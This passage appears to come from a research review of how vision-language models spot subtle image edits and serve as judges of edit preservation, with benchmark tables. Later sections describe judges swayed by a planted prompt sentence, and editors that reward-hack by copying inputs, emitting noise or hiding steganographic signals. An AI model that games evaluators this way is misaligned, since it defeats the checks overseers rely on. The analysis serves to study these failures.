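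*ReactBench* (Zhou, Jia and colleagues, 2026) includes a task on tracing alterations. An editor had moved, removed, added or replaced an object in each of 913 crowded photographs. Open models answered 10,956 questions about them, and the best, Qwen3.5-27B, got 79.9% right. Averaged over the models, accuracy was 64.7% on multiple-choice questions, 58.9% on yes-or-no questions and 27.5% on short answers.

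| Benchmark | Task | Test size | Best general-purpose model | Human score | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VDiff-Bench (Wan and colleagues) | Choose the true difference | 1,756 questions | Gemini 3.1 Pro, 89.6% | – | Weaker models call pairs with low-level changes identical |
| VLM-SubtleBench (Kim and colleagues) | Compare a named property | 11,700 questions | GPT-5-thinking, 77.8% | 95.5% | Wrong direction of movement, order of events or viewpoint |
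| DiffSpot (Zhang and colleagues) | List every difference | 4,400 pairs | Gemini 3.1 Pro, 40.7% of changes found | – | Missed changes in spacing, gradients and corners |
| MinCU (Mu and colleagues) | Describe and locate the change | 2,000 pairs | Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B, 51.8 out of 100 | – | Misplaced boxes, especially when the number of objects changes |
| ReactBench, alteration task (Zhou and colleagues) | Answer questions in three formats | 10,956 questions | Qwen3.5-27B, 79.9% | – | Treating the two images as identical |

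The same kind of model can thus look nearly reliable or quite poor depending on the task. Checking an edit for unrequested changes is most like the open listing in DiffSpot, because nobody can tell the model in advance which change to look for.

### Which changes models miss

In crowded scenes, models often miss objects that appear or vanish. Kim and colleagues tested GPT-4o on drawings of simple shapes, with 100 pairs at each level of difficulty. It was almost always right about a missing shape when there were four or fewer shapes, but its accuracy fell below 60% when there were more than 32. Larger shapes remained easier to track. On their full set of questions about missing or added objects, the best model scored 87.5%, compared with 97% for people.

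Models have more trouble with changes in position and number, perhaps because they have to match objects between the pictures instead of comparing the same spot. In VLM-SubtleBench, people answered 95% of questions about spatial changes correctly, compared with 59.9% for the best model. In MinCU, Qwen3-VL-Plus scored 67.6 when an object changed, 48.2 when it moved and 22.0 when the number of objects changed.

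The best model on VDiff-Bench correctly answered 95.9% of questions about a coloured region, but most of those image pairs came from edits meant to recolour something, so the changes tended to be obvious. When the brightness of a simple shape changed, GPT-4o's accuracy exceeded 70% only once the change reached about 25%, and at 5% it did little better than guessing. A 5% shift is about 13 levels out of 255, and many editors could alter the look of a wall with less.

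Vision-language models do well on text. The best model got 92.8% of the text questions in VDiff-Bench right, and Claude Opus 4.7 found 70.3% of the text changes in DiffSpot. By contrast, no model found more than 26.7% of the changed colour gradients, and the median model found only 4% of changes in line height.

Text changes altered few pixels, while gradient and line-height changes altered more. Across the 13 properties, how often models found a change had almost no correlation with the share of pixels that changed (−0.08) or with the distance between the two images' CLIP embeddings (0.06). Thirteen properties are too few to rule out a moderate relationship. Within a single property, however, larger changes were easier to find. Gemini 3.1 Pro found 60.5% of the largest changes and 22.7% of the smallest. Some of the smallest may be hard for people to find as well, since Zhang and colleagues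 required only that at least one pixel differ.

A model that catches an altered digit on a house number may overlook smoothed skin in the same edit, even if the smoothing affects far more pixels. Zhang and colleagues suggest that detection depends on whether the model can perceive and name the property that changed.

### Hints, difference images and training

Kim and colleagues gave GPT-5-main an image of the absolute difference between the two pictures along with the originals, which barely changed its average accuracy. Accuracy rose from 50.1% to 55.4% on spatial changes but fell from 84.5% to 80.1% on image quality. Drawing boxes around the three largest areas of difference raised accuracy on missing or added objects from 75.4% to 86.5%, but lowered it on image quality, where the pictures differed nearly everywhere and the boxes often missed the relevant differences. An editor that shifts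 the frame would cause the same problem.

Placing both pictures side by side in a single image lowered accuracy from 71.3% to 68.2%, possibly because this leaves less detail for each picture.

In ReactBench, models answered 50.4% of questions correctly without a hint, 63.7% when the question named the type of edit, and 44.6% when it named the location. In the published examples, the location hint comes with a short-answer question and the edit-type hint with multiple choice, so the format may explain part of the gap between the two hints.

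Reasoning step by step doesn't reliably help models find small differences. It lowered accuracy on ReactBench's alteration task for nine of the 11 models that Zhou and colleagues tested with and without it. The wrong answers were sorted by cause using a language model. In 47.7% of them, the tested model had described both pictures in detail but treated them as identical, and in 42.0% it had compared them only coarsely. In VLM-SubtleBench, GPT-5-main gained 1.8 points from reasoning. When Kim and colleagues had it describe the differences before answering, it often wrote that there were none and then got the question wrong.

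Training on pairs of similar images has a larger effect. Mu and colleagues trained Qwen3-VL-2B on about 8,000 pairs, teaching it to name the changed object, give its rough location and then describe the change. Its score rose from 13.3 to 82.9, well above the scores of much larger general-purpose models. The researchers left the visual encoder unchanged, so its features must already have held enough information to identify most of these changes. Part of the gain surely came from learning the required answer format. Still, the result suggests that many misses happen when the language model compares the images, after the encoder has captured the detail.

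### Results for newer models

None of these five benchmarks includes results for GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 or Gemini 4. Evidence on current models comes from broader tests of perception. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 easy questions, some with images, grouped into families of four close variants. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but averaged 85.8% when they had to be right consistently. GPT-6.2 Astra led on this stricter measure with 92.4%, according to *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026).

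Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with perception than with text and symbols. This share depends partly on how many of the questions involve images. The questions involve tasks like counting mugs or naming the colours in a neon sign, so they don't show how often GPT-6.2 Astra would miss a slightly darker wall. *HumanSightBench* (2026), with 2,876 questions that people find easy, also reports consistent weaknesses in perception.

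The drop from 97% to about 86% matters to anyone checking many edits. If a model has a 97% chance of judging each picture correctly and its errors are independent, it gets four in a row right 89% of the time and 100 in a row about 5% of the time.

### Do models miss what people miss?

Both people and models struggle with small objects in crowded scenes, though probably for different reasons. People have to attend to each item in turn, but they find nearly all changes if they can search for minutes. A VLM has the tokens of both pictures available throughout, so the second picture doesn't overwrite the first. But if the encoder or the resizing has removed a detail, more reasoning over the same tokens can't recover it. If the detail is still there and the model misses the change, the error resembles failed comparison, one of the proposed explanations of change blindness in people.

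The gap between people and weaker models is wider for changes that cover the whole picture. In VLM-SubtleBench, people correctly chose which of two video frames had better quality 99% of the time, judging by blur, noise, exposure and compression. The best model reached 87.6%, and LLaVA-NeXT-7B was at chance. In VDiff-Bench, several models called most of the noisy or smoothed portraits identical to the originals, while the strongest models detected every case of noise.

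People might do worse if nobody mentioned quality, since they tend to be lenient about blur when judging from memory. Both a person and a weak model could miss a faint tint across a picture.

Language may give people and models another shared blind spot, since both may overlook things that nobody bothers to describe, such as the texture of a wall. The marginal objects in the flicker experiment were those that nobody had mentioned when describing the scene, and the captions that many visual encoders learn from leave out the same sort of detail. Testing this idea would require giving people and models the same image pairs and the same open question, with no hint about what had changed.

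Such a test could not rely only on differences that people had found, because it would leave out the ones people miss. Wan and colleagues observed that, for image pairs from an older benchmark, Gemini 3.5 listed the known differences as well as detailed changes in camera angle that were missing from the benchmark's answer key.

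## Vision-language models as judges of what an edit preserved

A judge has to find the differences between the original and edited images, decide whether the instruction asked for or implied each one, assess how serious each one is, and score the edit. It can make a mistake at any of these steps, and you can't tell which from the score alone.

### Scores and preferences

A judge usually receives the source image, the edited image, the instruction and a prompt that explains what to assess. In *GMO-E²DIT*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2026) used Gemini 3 Pro as the judge to test editors on 1,000 edits of product images for online shops. It gave each edit separate whole-number scores from 1 to 10 for carrying out the instruction, the quality of the edited regions and preserving the background.

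For the background, the rubric requires "pixel-level background preservation" for a 10 and allows "imperceptible drift" for a 7, 8 or 9. A visible unintended change that leaves the structure in place scores 4 to 6, and a major one scores lower. The 7 to 9 band is hard to apply because a judge has no reason to deduct points for drift it can't perceive, and any drift it can perceive belongs in a lower band. Telling a 9 from a 10 would require comparing pixels, but a VLM works from the features of patches in images that may have been shrunk.

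The ranking of the best editors depends on this distinction. When the instructions named exact regions, four commercial editors averaged between 9.07 and 9.49 for the background, and the researchers' own system averaged 9.85. Scores are whole numbers, so an average of 9.49 means that at least 49% of the edits received a 10, and an average of 9.85 means at least 85% did. If the commercial editors regenerate the whole picture, as most editors do, hardly any of their edits can have preserved every background pixel, so a 10 probably means only that the judge found nothing wrong.

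Guo and colleagues also asked people to compare editors on 1,000 edits with vaguer instructions. People preferred the researchers' system for consistency in 27.5% of cases and Nano Banana Pro, a commercial editor, in 26.5%. The judge gave Nano Banana Pro a slightly higher background score, 9.04 against 8.87. Both differences are small, so they are weak evidence of whether the judge agrees with people on individual edits.

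Other judges compare two edits of the same picture and name the better one. The preservation prompt in *GEditBench v2*, by Jiang and colleagues, tells the judge to identify the area the edit instruction targets, ignore it and compare everything else with the source image. It lists what to look for: shifts in style, colour or lighting; objects that have appeared, vanished or become distorted; and texture that has become "blurry, artificially smooth, or noisy". The judge then answers "Image A", "Image B" or "Tie", without giving reasons.

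Comparing every pair of edits takes more work than scoring each edit once. Sixteen candidate edits need 16 scores but 120 comparisons.

### Agreement with people

In *PreserveReward*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) used three sets of human judgements to measure how often general-purpose VLMs agree with people about which of two edits better preserved the source. One of these sets, EditReward-Bench, comes from the team that developed the reward model EditScore, and is not the benchmark that Wu and colleagues built for EditReward.

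| Judge | EditReward-Bench | EditReward-Compass | EBench-18K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 39.8% | 39.2% | 56.7% |
| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | 60.0% | 68.9% | 72.9% |
| MiniMax-M3 | 69.3% | 77.8% | 62.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 73.3% | 73.6% | 67.0% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 75.8% | 77.3% | 78.5% |
| Kimi K3 | 76.9% | 75.7% | 78.1% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 79.0% | 81.5% | 77.5% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 82.7% | 79.7% | 77.9% |

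Small gaps in this table mean little. The EditReward-Compass percentages are consistent with a test of 617 pairs, and if that is the size, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6.1 Sol differ by only 11 pairs. The larger gaps show that finding differences and judging them are separate skills. Gemini 3.1 Pro was better than Kimi K3 at picking out true differences in VDiff-Bench, but Kimi K3 agrees with people more often on all three of these tests.

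Qwen3.5-9B's 39.8% should be compared with a chance accuracy below 50%. The judge scores the two edits separately, and the researchers check whether the edit people preferred has the higher score. If people had a preference, a tied score counts as an error. A judge that picked at random among five scores would tie on 20% of such pairs and get half of the rest right, for an accuracy of 40%. With three scores, its accuracy would be 33%.

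More generally, if people always have a preference,

accuracy = (1 − share of ties) × accuracy on the remaining pairs

Qwen3.5-9B could therefore get 39.8% by giving both edits the same score on 43% of all pairs and being right on 70% of the rest. It could also tie rarely and often prefer the wrong edit, for instance because it favors the more attractive picture. Li and colleagues don't report how often the judges tied, so we can't tell from their results which explanation is right.

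Results from direct comparison make ties a likely cause. Jiang and colleagues tested Qwen3-VL-8B, an older model of similar size, on the preservation part of the same EditReward-Bench. When asked to choose between the two edits, it agreed with people on 72.3% of pairs. GPT-5.1 reached 78.7% and Gemini 3 Pro 87.3%. The researchers also tried both methods on four VLMs, and all four agreed with people more often when they compared the edits directly. They suggest that judges tend to give similar scores to unfamiliar kinds of edit. A slight change of colour may also be worth less than one point, in which case a whole-number score may not reflect it.

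Agreement was weaker on some types of edit than the averages suggest. GPT-5.1 agreed with people on only 63.0% of pairs in which the editor had to remove an object, and on 50.9% of those in which it had to extract one from its surroundings. Gemini 3 Pro agreed with people on 83.6% and 78.9% of these pairs, respectively.

Jiang and colleagues built a second test, VCReward-Bench, from 3,506 pairs of edits that experts had compared. Gemini 3 Pro agreed with the experts on 87.1% of the pairs, GPT-5.1 on 76.9% and Qwen3-VL-8B on 73.1%. The researchers kept a pair only if the edit with better preservation was at least as good in instruction following, visual quality and overall preference. This removes pairs that differ mainly in how well they follow the instruction, but it also removes the hardest cases, where one edit carries out more of the request and the other preserves more of the source.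 As a result, a judge is never wrong on this test for choosing the better edit overall.

Like the tests of similarity metrics, these tests all treat human preferences as the correct answers, so a judge can lose a point for detecting smoothed skin that the experts overlooked.

### Noise and planted changes

*Do MLLM Judges Judge the Edit?* presents EditJudgeBias, a test of judges that does not rely only on human preferences. The researchers took 1,196 edits and added 13 cues that should not affect how well the requested edit was done. Some cues altered the edited picture, for example by brightening it or adding a sticker. Two added a sentence to the prompt, and one swapped the order of two edits. Five judges scored instruction following, editing quality and detail preservation from 1 to 10, with and without the cues.

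The researchers also measured how much the scores vary on their own. They re-saved each edited picture as a high-quality JPEG, which makes no visible difference, and they asked each judge the same question again for 200 edits. Gemini 3.5 Flash's preservation score typically moved by about 1.7 points after the re-save and by 1.5 points when nothing had changed. Kimi K2.5's score moved by 0.3 and 0.2 points.

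Noise of this size can hide a small change. If the errors follow a normal distribution, an average movement of 1.5 points means that the difference between two scores of the same picture has a standard deviation of about 1.9. If a tinted wall lowered the score by half a point on average, the tinted version would score below the untinted one only about 60% of the time. One would have to score each version 57 times and average the results for the half-point difference to reach two standard errors. Real errors may be less regular, for example if most scores stay the same and a few change a lot.

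Low noise doesn't make a judge sensitive either. Measuring sensitivity requires changes of known size, and some of the cues, such as an added sticker or a brighter picture, can serve this purpose. Nobody requested these changes, so a good judge of preservation should deduct points for them. The researchers treat the cues as harmless because they leave the requested edit intact, and they instructed their human annotators to ignore whether the picture merely looked brighter or had something added. They acknowledge, however, that some of the deductions may be legitimate.

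| Cue | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Kimi K2.5 | Qwen3.5-plus | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sticker on up to 4% of the picture | −1.71 | −1.46 | −0.74 | −1.43 | −0.45 |
| Black border | −1.06 | −0.42 | −0.45 | −0.61 | −0.40 |
| Brightness raised by 20% | −0.30 | −0.09 | −0.32 | −0.25 | −0.16 |
| Warm tint, more contrast, sharpening | −0.17 | +0.16 | −0.24 | −0.10 | −0.14 |
| Saturation raised by 20% | −0.06 | +0.03 | −0.05 | −0.08 | +0.02 |
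| Sentence saying that reviewers liked the edit | +0.51 | +0.69 | +0.22 | +0.21 | +0.30 |

The table gives the average change in the preservation score. Raising the brightness by 20% affects the whole picture, taking a mid-grey pixel from level 128 to about 154, yet no judge deducted more than a third of a point for it on average. Raising the saturation barely lowered the scores. The researchers count a judge that ignores saturation as robust, but it is little help to someone checking whether an editor has shifted a photograph's colours.

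An average change can also hide many pictures whose scores didn't change. Kimi K2.5's preservation score changed by 0.51 points on average when the picture became brighter, counting rises and falls alike. Because scores are whole numbers, any change is at least one point, so at least 49% of the brightened pictures kept the same score.

The sticker had a larger effect, but Gemini 3.5 Flash's average deduction of 1.46 points is no larger than the typical difference between two of its answers to the same question. Under the same normal approximation, a picture with the sticker would score below its clean version about 78% of the time, compared with 52% for a picture with raised brightness.

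A sentence in the prompt could affect the judges' scores more than a change to the picture. All five judges raised the preservation score, by 0.21 to 0.69 points on average, after reading that previous reviewers had rated the edit very highly. For GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-4o, this increase was larger than the average deduction for a brighter picture. When the judges compared two edits, the researchers told them that 90% of people preferred one of them. Agreement with people's real preferences fell by 19 to 29 percentage points when this was the edit people had rejected.

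Judges can also be sensitive to the order of the pictures. The researchers showed the models 616 pairs of edits, asked which edit in each pair was better overall, and then repeated the question with the order swapped. Qwen3.5-plus reversed 60.9% of its preferences after the swap, compared with 10.5% when it answered the identical question again. In the original order, it agreed with people on 49.9% of the pairs for which it named a winner, no better than guessing. Gemini 3.5 Flash had the noisiest scores of the five judges when rating edits separately, but it was the steadiest in this test and kept 89.9% of its verdicts after the swap.

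One remedy for position bias is to accept a winner only if the judge picks it in both orders. This raised GPT-5.5's agreement with people from 84.5% to 89.0%, but only 80.8% of the pairs received a verdict. With Qwen3.5-plus, only 31.1% did, and agreement on those was just 36.7%. A judge that can't see a difference between two edits has little basis for choosing except their position, so the discarded pairs may include many with small differences. The researchers didn't test this, since they didn't control how much the two edits differed.

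Combining judges doesn't remove these tendencies. When the researchers put the five judges' scores on a common scale, the median score still rose with the claim about previous reviewers and fell with the sticker.

An unrequested change can even earn a higher score. Hwang and colleagues tested this in 2025 with FRAME, a study of judges that rate pictures generated from text. According to *Do MLLM Judges Judge the Edit?*, FRAME covered eight visual manipulations and showed that they can inflate scores. Hwang and colleagues did not verify that the manipulations left picture quality unchanged, so part of the increase could have been deserved.

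Judges of edits also see the source, which gives them a reason to deduct points for an addition that might otherwise look attractive. Most visual cues in EditJudgeBias lowered the scores. But when the edit instructions had nothing to do with colour or light, the warm tint with extra contrast raised Gemini 3.5 Flash's combined score by 0.37 points on a scale from 3 to 30 (95% confidence interval 0.06 to 0.70). GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.5 lowered their scores for the same change.

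### Failing to see and failing to report

A model judge, like a human rater, may give a high preservation score to a portrait with smoothed skin because it missed the smoothing. It may also have detected the smoothing but not counted it, either because of how the question was worded or because the rubric treats such a change as minor.

EditJudgeBias hints that the wording of the question matters. The researchers used Gemini 3.5 Flash both as a judge and to check that the cues were harmless. For the check, it received the edited picture with and without the cue and answered four questions, one of them about detail preservation. For 108 of 110 pictures with a sticker, it answered that nothing relevant had changed. As a judge, the same model deducted an average of 1.46 points for preservation. It could evidently detect the stickers, so its answers in the check reflect what it counted as a relevant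 change. The check was about whether the requested edit had survived, which may explain the difference.

Shin (2026), in *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models*, studied this kind of omission directly. The inattentional gap is the difference between what a model reports about an input when asked an open question and what it reports when given a narrow task. Shin counts only inputs for which the model mentions the item in answer to the open question, which excludes items the model could not report in the first place.

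In the first experiment, four models read 64 short descriptions of chest scans, each mentioning a lung nodule and a second, life-threatening finding. When asked to report all clinically significant findings, the models almost always included the life-threatening one. When asked for a detailed work-up of the nodule, GPT-4o included the life-threatening finding in 8% of cases and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 48%. Poor vision can't explain these omissions, because the models received the findings as text.

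In the second experiment, Shin placed a yellow star or a faint disc in one of two positions on each of 12 chest pictures, which gave 48 test images. The models either counted pairs of ribs or described everything they could see, "including anything unexpected or artificial". While counting ribs, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini never mentioned the star, and two Claude models mentioned it about half the time. In the open descriptions, the four models mentioned it 79% to 96% of the time.

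Some of those mentions could have been guesses prompted by the question, since GPT-4o also reported an artificial object in 36% of pictures that had none. Shin therefore calculated d′, which was between 1.4 and 2.3 for the four models, so they could tell pictures with an artificial object from pictures without one.

One could object that a model told to count ribs is right to talk only about ribs. Shin replies that people in the comparable experiments also miss things because of their assigned task. This is a fair defence of the comparison, but it doesn't explain what happens inside the model. In the usual VLM design, the visual encoder produces the same features for any question, so the star was equally available to the language model in both conditions. The language model may have detected the star without mentioning it, or it may never have used those features because the task didn't require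 them. The open-ended question also mentioned artificial objects, which could have helped the model find the star.

Several things limit how far the result applies to edits. Shin used single pictures, so the models never had to compare a source image with its edited version, and a yellow star on a chest scan is much easier to notice than a slightly darker wall. Shin also left three flagship models out of the image test, and these differed widely on the text test. With narrow instructions, Claude Opus 4.8 still reported the second finding in 83% to 96% of cases, while GPT-5 never reported it in its valid answers.

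The task also differs, because a prompt about preservation tells the judge to look for unrequested changes. The gap should matter more when a judge only has to say whether the glasses are there or give a single overall score. It could also affect changes that a detailed prompt fails to list. For example, the prompt in *GEditBench v2* mentions colour, lighting, objects and texture but not a shift of the frame, so a judge that works through the list might miss such a shift.

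Shin's other results suggest that short answers are part of the problem. Asking a single question about the nodule cut the average answer from 1,770 characters to 189, and the models almost never mentioned the second finding. With three questions, the answers grew longer and one Claude model mentioned the second finding in 88% of cases, although the OpenAI models still did not. A judge that returns only a score or a winner gives an even shorter answer, but a model that leaves a change out of its written answer may still account for it in its score.

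Jiang and colleagues tested whether judges improve when they write down their reasons before answering, using five versions of each prompt. Doing so made little difference to Gemini 3 Pro and significantly lowered Qwen3-VL-8B's agreement with people, which suggests that short answers aren't the main cause of bad judgements. The researchers suspect that a long text draws the smaller model's attention away from the images and leads it to describe things that aren't there. However, their prompts asked for an analysis of the same narrow question, so the results don't show what would happen if judges were asked for an open-ended list of differences.

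Shin tested such a remedy. A second model checked the first model's report against the original description for critical findings the report had left out. It recovered all 24 missing findings and raised 3 false alerts on 24 descriptions without any. An image judge could similarly be paired with a second model that lists every difference before any score is assigned. This would help only with changes the second model can find, and even the best model in DiffSpot missed more than half. Shin's second model didn't have this difficulty because the findings were written out in the text.

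Planted changes could show why a judge fails to penalize an unrequested change, as they could for raters. For example, a researcher could show the same judge edited pictures with and without a darker wall and ask it, in separate sessions, to score the preservation, list all differences, and say whether the wall has changed. If the judge lists the darker wall but doesn't lower its score, it found the change but didn't count it. If it identifies the change only when asked about the wall, it could detect the change but didn't find or report it unprompted. If its answers about the wall are the same for changed and unchanged pictures, it probably can't detect the difference.

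## How training exploits what a judge misses

A judge that overlooks a darker wall gets one benchmark item wrong, but in training the same oversight affects thousands of candidate edits, and the scores determine which kinds of edit become more common. Training may then fail to correct the editor's tendency to darken walls. It may also strengthen the tendency if darker walls happen to raise another score, and only this second case is reward hacking.

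### Tied scores leave a change uncorrected

In Chen and colleagues' training loop, a candidate gains only by scoring better than the rest of its group. If every candidate gets the same preservation reward, their preservation advantages are all zero, so preservation doesn't affect that update. A small constant added to the standard deviation prevents division by zero in that case.

Chen and colleagues skip a group when both the preservation and the execution rewards are tied. They also remove prompts that are trivial or impossible for the untrained editor, which leaves few such groups. But if only the preservation rewards are tied, they keep the group, and the execution rewards alone determine which candidates become more likely.

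A judge that sometimes catches a change still produces many ties. Suppose that 8 of 16 candidates for "add glasses" have smoothed skin, that the candidates don't otherwise differ in preservation, and that the judge catches each case independently 15% of the time. It then misses all eight in 0.85⁸, or 27%, of such groups, and all 16 candidates tie on preservation. At a detection rate of 90%, this would almost never happen.

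Even a perfect judge can't correct a flaw that all the candidates share equally. If all 16 have the same smoothed skin and lose the same number of points, the advantages are zero again. This kind of training can only reinforce edits the editor already produces.

Dividing by the standard deviation also magnifies rare differences. If 15 candidates score 0 and one scores −1, that one has an advantage of about −3.9 and the others have about +0.26. When the −1 is a false alarm, training strongly discourages a harmless edit. Random false alarms should roughly cancel over many groups, but they make the real signal harder to learn from.

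Chen and colleagues also trained an editor without the preservation reward. Its average score on EditScore, a 0-to-10 reward model, fell from 5.21 to 4.09, and they report that it edited too much and damaged content outside the target. A judge that misses only subtle changes should do less harm, because it would still penalise obvious ones.

Flaws can grow even when no reward favours them. In an experiment in *Flow Matching Policy Gradients* (2025), researchers repeatedly trained Stable Diffusion 1.5, a text-to-image model, on its own output. They set every advantage to 1, so training preferred no picture over any other. The pictures became blurry when the prompt's influence was set low, and oversaturated with sharp geometric artefacts when it was set higher. Both versions broke down after a few hundred rounds. The researchers note that people sometimes cannot see such artefacts until repeated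 training amplifies them.

This experiment only loosely resembles the case of tied scores, because a tied group has advantages of 0, not 1, and so doesn't train the editor to imitate its own output. But it means that an increase in colour saturation after training doesn't by itself prove that the editor exploited a judge.

### When an unrequested change pays

Suppose an unrequested change raises some other reward by b, perhaps because smoother skin makes a portrait look more polished. The judge catches the change with probability p and then deducts c for preservation. If training adds the rewards together, the average effect of the change on the total is

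gain = b − p × c

Training favours the change whenever b is greater than pc. With invented values of 0.2 for b and 1 for c, a change that the judge catches 90% of the time loses 0.7 on average, while one it catches 15% of the time gains 0.05. The break-even detection rate is 20%. Lower rates are realistic for some changes, since the median model in DiffSpot found only 4% of changes in line height.

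False alarms weaken the deterrent further. If the judge also deducts c from a fraction f of edits without the change, then

gain = b − (p − f) × c

When p is 0.3 and f is 0.15, the average gain is again 0.05, even though the detection rate is above 20%. A judge that complains equally often about changed and unchanged pictures has a d′ of zero and doesn't deter the change at all.

The size of the deduction matters as much as the detection rate. If the judge detects every case of smoothed skin but deducts only 0.1, smoothing still raises the score by 0.1 on average. A judge that detects a change but barely penalizes it can therefore have the same effect on training as one that misses it.

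These formulas assume that training adds the raw rewards. Chen and colleagues instead normalise each reward within its group, which can turn a small b into a strong incentive. If half of a large group has smoothed skin and nothing else affects the execution scores, the smoothed candidates lead by 2 standard deviations in execution, however small b is. If the judge catches 90% of them and makes no false alarms, they trail by only about 1.8 standard deviations in preservation. With equal weights, training would favour the smoothing despite the high detection rate. In practice, other factors also affect execution scores. If the variation from those factors had a standard deviation of 0.25, a b of 0.2 would give a lead of only about 0.7 standard deviations, and training would discourage the smoothing.

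Some changes may never reach the judge. Khanna and colleagues did fine-tuning at 1,024 by 1,024 pixels, then reinforcement learning at 512 by 512. The smaller size saves a great deal of computation, but flaws that appear only at the larger size do not affect the rewards.

Real judges penalise some changes only weakly. In *Do MLLM Judges Judge the Edit?*, they deducted little for a brighter picture and almost nothing for a more saturated one. The extra saturation did not move any of the five judges' three ratings beyond both of the study's noise measures. A small gain elsewhere could therefore lead training to favour more saturated pictures.

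It is less clear whether an editor would gain from making small unrequested changes. Gemini 3.5 Flash gave higher scores to edits with the warm tint, while two other judges gave them lower scores, so the same change could raise a score under one judge and lower it under another. When judges compared two edits directly, saturation and the tint had little effect on which one they chose. The researchers didn't train an editor on any of these scores.

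### Copies, noise and silhouettes

Researchers have documented several cases in which an editor or generator did learn to exploit its reward. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Trust Your Critic*, first trained an editor with an equal-weight sum:

reward = 0.5 × execution + 0.5 × preservation

Both scores ran from 0 to 1. The editor learned to return pictures that were nearly identical to the input.

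If execution and preservation are weighted equally, a perfect copy of the original image scores 0 for execution and 1 for preservation, an average of 0.5. A real edit that scores 0.5 and 0.4 averages only 0.45. Copying wins whenever an edit's two scores add up to less than 1, which is likely for difficult requests. Zhao and colleagues point out that preserving a picture is also easier to learn than editing it.

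They then raised the weight for execution to 0.6, which helped only slightly. The copy now gets 0.4 and the example edit 0.46, but a weaker edit with scores of 0.35 and 0.4 gets 0.37 and still loses to the copy. *JoyAI-Image* (2026), a paper on a model that generates and edits pictures, also replaces simple weighting with a rule that puts execution first, to prevent reward hacking on consistency.

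The judge may have scored these copies correctly, since a copy preserves everything and deserves no credit for making the requested edit. The problem was how the training combined the two scores. A copy also contains no unrequested changes, so this hack doesn't show that editors exploit a judge's failure to detect them.

The next case is closer to a failure of the judge. Chen and colleagues trained one version of their editor on preservation alone, subtracting one point from the reward for each unintended change that the VLM confirmed from a list. By about step 170 of 230, the editor was producing high-frequency noise. The number of confirmed changes fell towards zero, so the reward approached its maximum, while EditScore rated the pictures at about 0.

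Noise changes nearly everything in a photograph, so the count should have been high. One step in building the list may explain why it wasn't. That step drops vague entries and rewrites the rest as single changes that the VLM can check by eye, and "the whole picture is ruined" doesn't fit that format well. The VLM may also have treated the noise as a failure to carry out the instruction, which this version of the reward ignored. Counting also gives every entry the same weight, so a ruined picture with one entry would beat a good edit with two tiny flaws.

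Khanna and colleagues trained an image editor to place a product in a new scene, such as a bottle on a bathroom shelf. Their similarity reward compared embeddings of the product cropped from the input and output images, so the background could change freely. But the easiest way to keep the crops alike was to reproduce the input. The training setup also rewarded correct lettering, which a copy preserves.

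| Measure | Before reinforcement learning | After |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP similarity of the product | 0.879 | 0.954 |
| DINO similarity of the product | 0.695 | 0.880 |
| Product consistency, rated by GPT-5.1 | 8.28 | 9.09 |
| Text fidelity, rated by GPT-5.1 | 7.59 | 9.21 |
| Aesthetics and instruction following, rated by GPT-5.1 | 8.16 | 5.39 |
| Average of the three ratings | 8.01 | 7.90 |

Khanna and colleagues considered the editor unusable for making advertisements, but the measures of preservation alone suggested that the training had worked very well. The average of the three GPT-5.1 ratings hardly fell, and only the rating that included instruction following showed the problem.

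Zhao and colleagues saw a similar failure in a text-to-image model that they rewarded only for including what the prompt described. For short prompts that named an object, the model tended to draw a black silhouette, which technically satisfied the prompt.

Exploitation can also happen without any training. Some methods adjust a single picture step by step to raise a reward. *Training-Free Reward-Guided Image Editing via Trajectory Optimal Control* (2025) reports that the simplest version leaves the source mostly unchanged but adds severe artefacts, which the researchers consider a clear sign of reward hacking.

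A person could spot all of these failures at a glance. They show that optimisation finds weaknesses in a reward, but not that it finds subtle ones. Researchers usually discover them by looking at the pictures, so the published cases are mostly visible ones. Researchers could miss a slight loss of skin texture for the same reasons that raters do.

### Signals hidden in the picture

*CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography* (Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler, 2017) describes a well-known example of a faint exploit that predates today's instruction-based editors. Two networks were trained together, one to turn aerial photographs into street maps and the other to turn the maps back into photographs. Training penalised differences between the original photograph and the reconstructed one.

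A street map leaves out most of what an aerial photograph shows, such as small dark spots on a roof, yet the second network reproduced these details accurately. The first network had stored them in the map as a high-frequency pattern that was nearly invisible until the researchers amplified it. They could also make the second network produce a photograph of a completely different place by adding a suitable pattern to a map.

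An editor that learns from a VLM's scores is less likely to develop such a code. In CycleGAN, both networks could adapt to each other, and the gradient showed exactly how each pixel of the map affected the reconstruction. A VLM judge normally stays fixed during training, and the editor receives only a score for the finished picture, so it would have to produce a useful pattern by chance before training could reinforce it.

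The reward that Khanna and colleagues eventually chose involves a similar round trip. A VLM captions the product in the edited picture, and the reward measures how closely the caption matches the original product description. In principle, a faint pattern that made the VLM write the right caption would earn a high reward, even if the product looked wrong. The results don't suggest that this happened. DINO similarity, which wasn't part of the reward, rose from 0.695 to 0.799, and a pattern that affected only the captions would not be expected to raise it. There seems to be no published case of an editor hiding a signal for a VLM judge.

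### Changes designed to escape people

Researchers have designed image changes for people to overlook. *Towards exploiting change blindness for image processing* (Le Moan, Farup and Blahová, 2018) describes an automatic method that Ma and colleagues developed in 2013. The method inserts, deletes, replaces or resizes an object and fills any gap with matching texture. It then predicts how hard the change will be to find, using a formula based on how eye-catching each part of the scene is. In a test with 100 pairs of pictures and 30 people, the predictions had a correlation of 0.75 with the time people took to find the changes.

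With a predictor like this, a program can generate many changes and keep those close to a chosen difficulty. Le Moan and Pedersen report that Verma and colleagues developed a partly automatic method for producing image pairs with a desired degree of change blindness. The method relies on salience imbalance, one of the three features in Le Moan and Pedersen's own model of search times.

Le Moan and colleagues wanted to save storage space by simplifying textures that people overlook. Their method has four steps.

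1. It separates the main object from the background and leaves the object alone.
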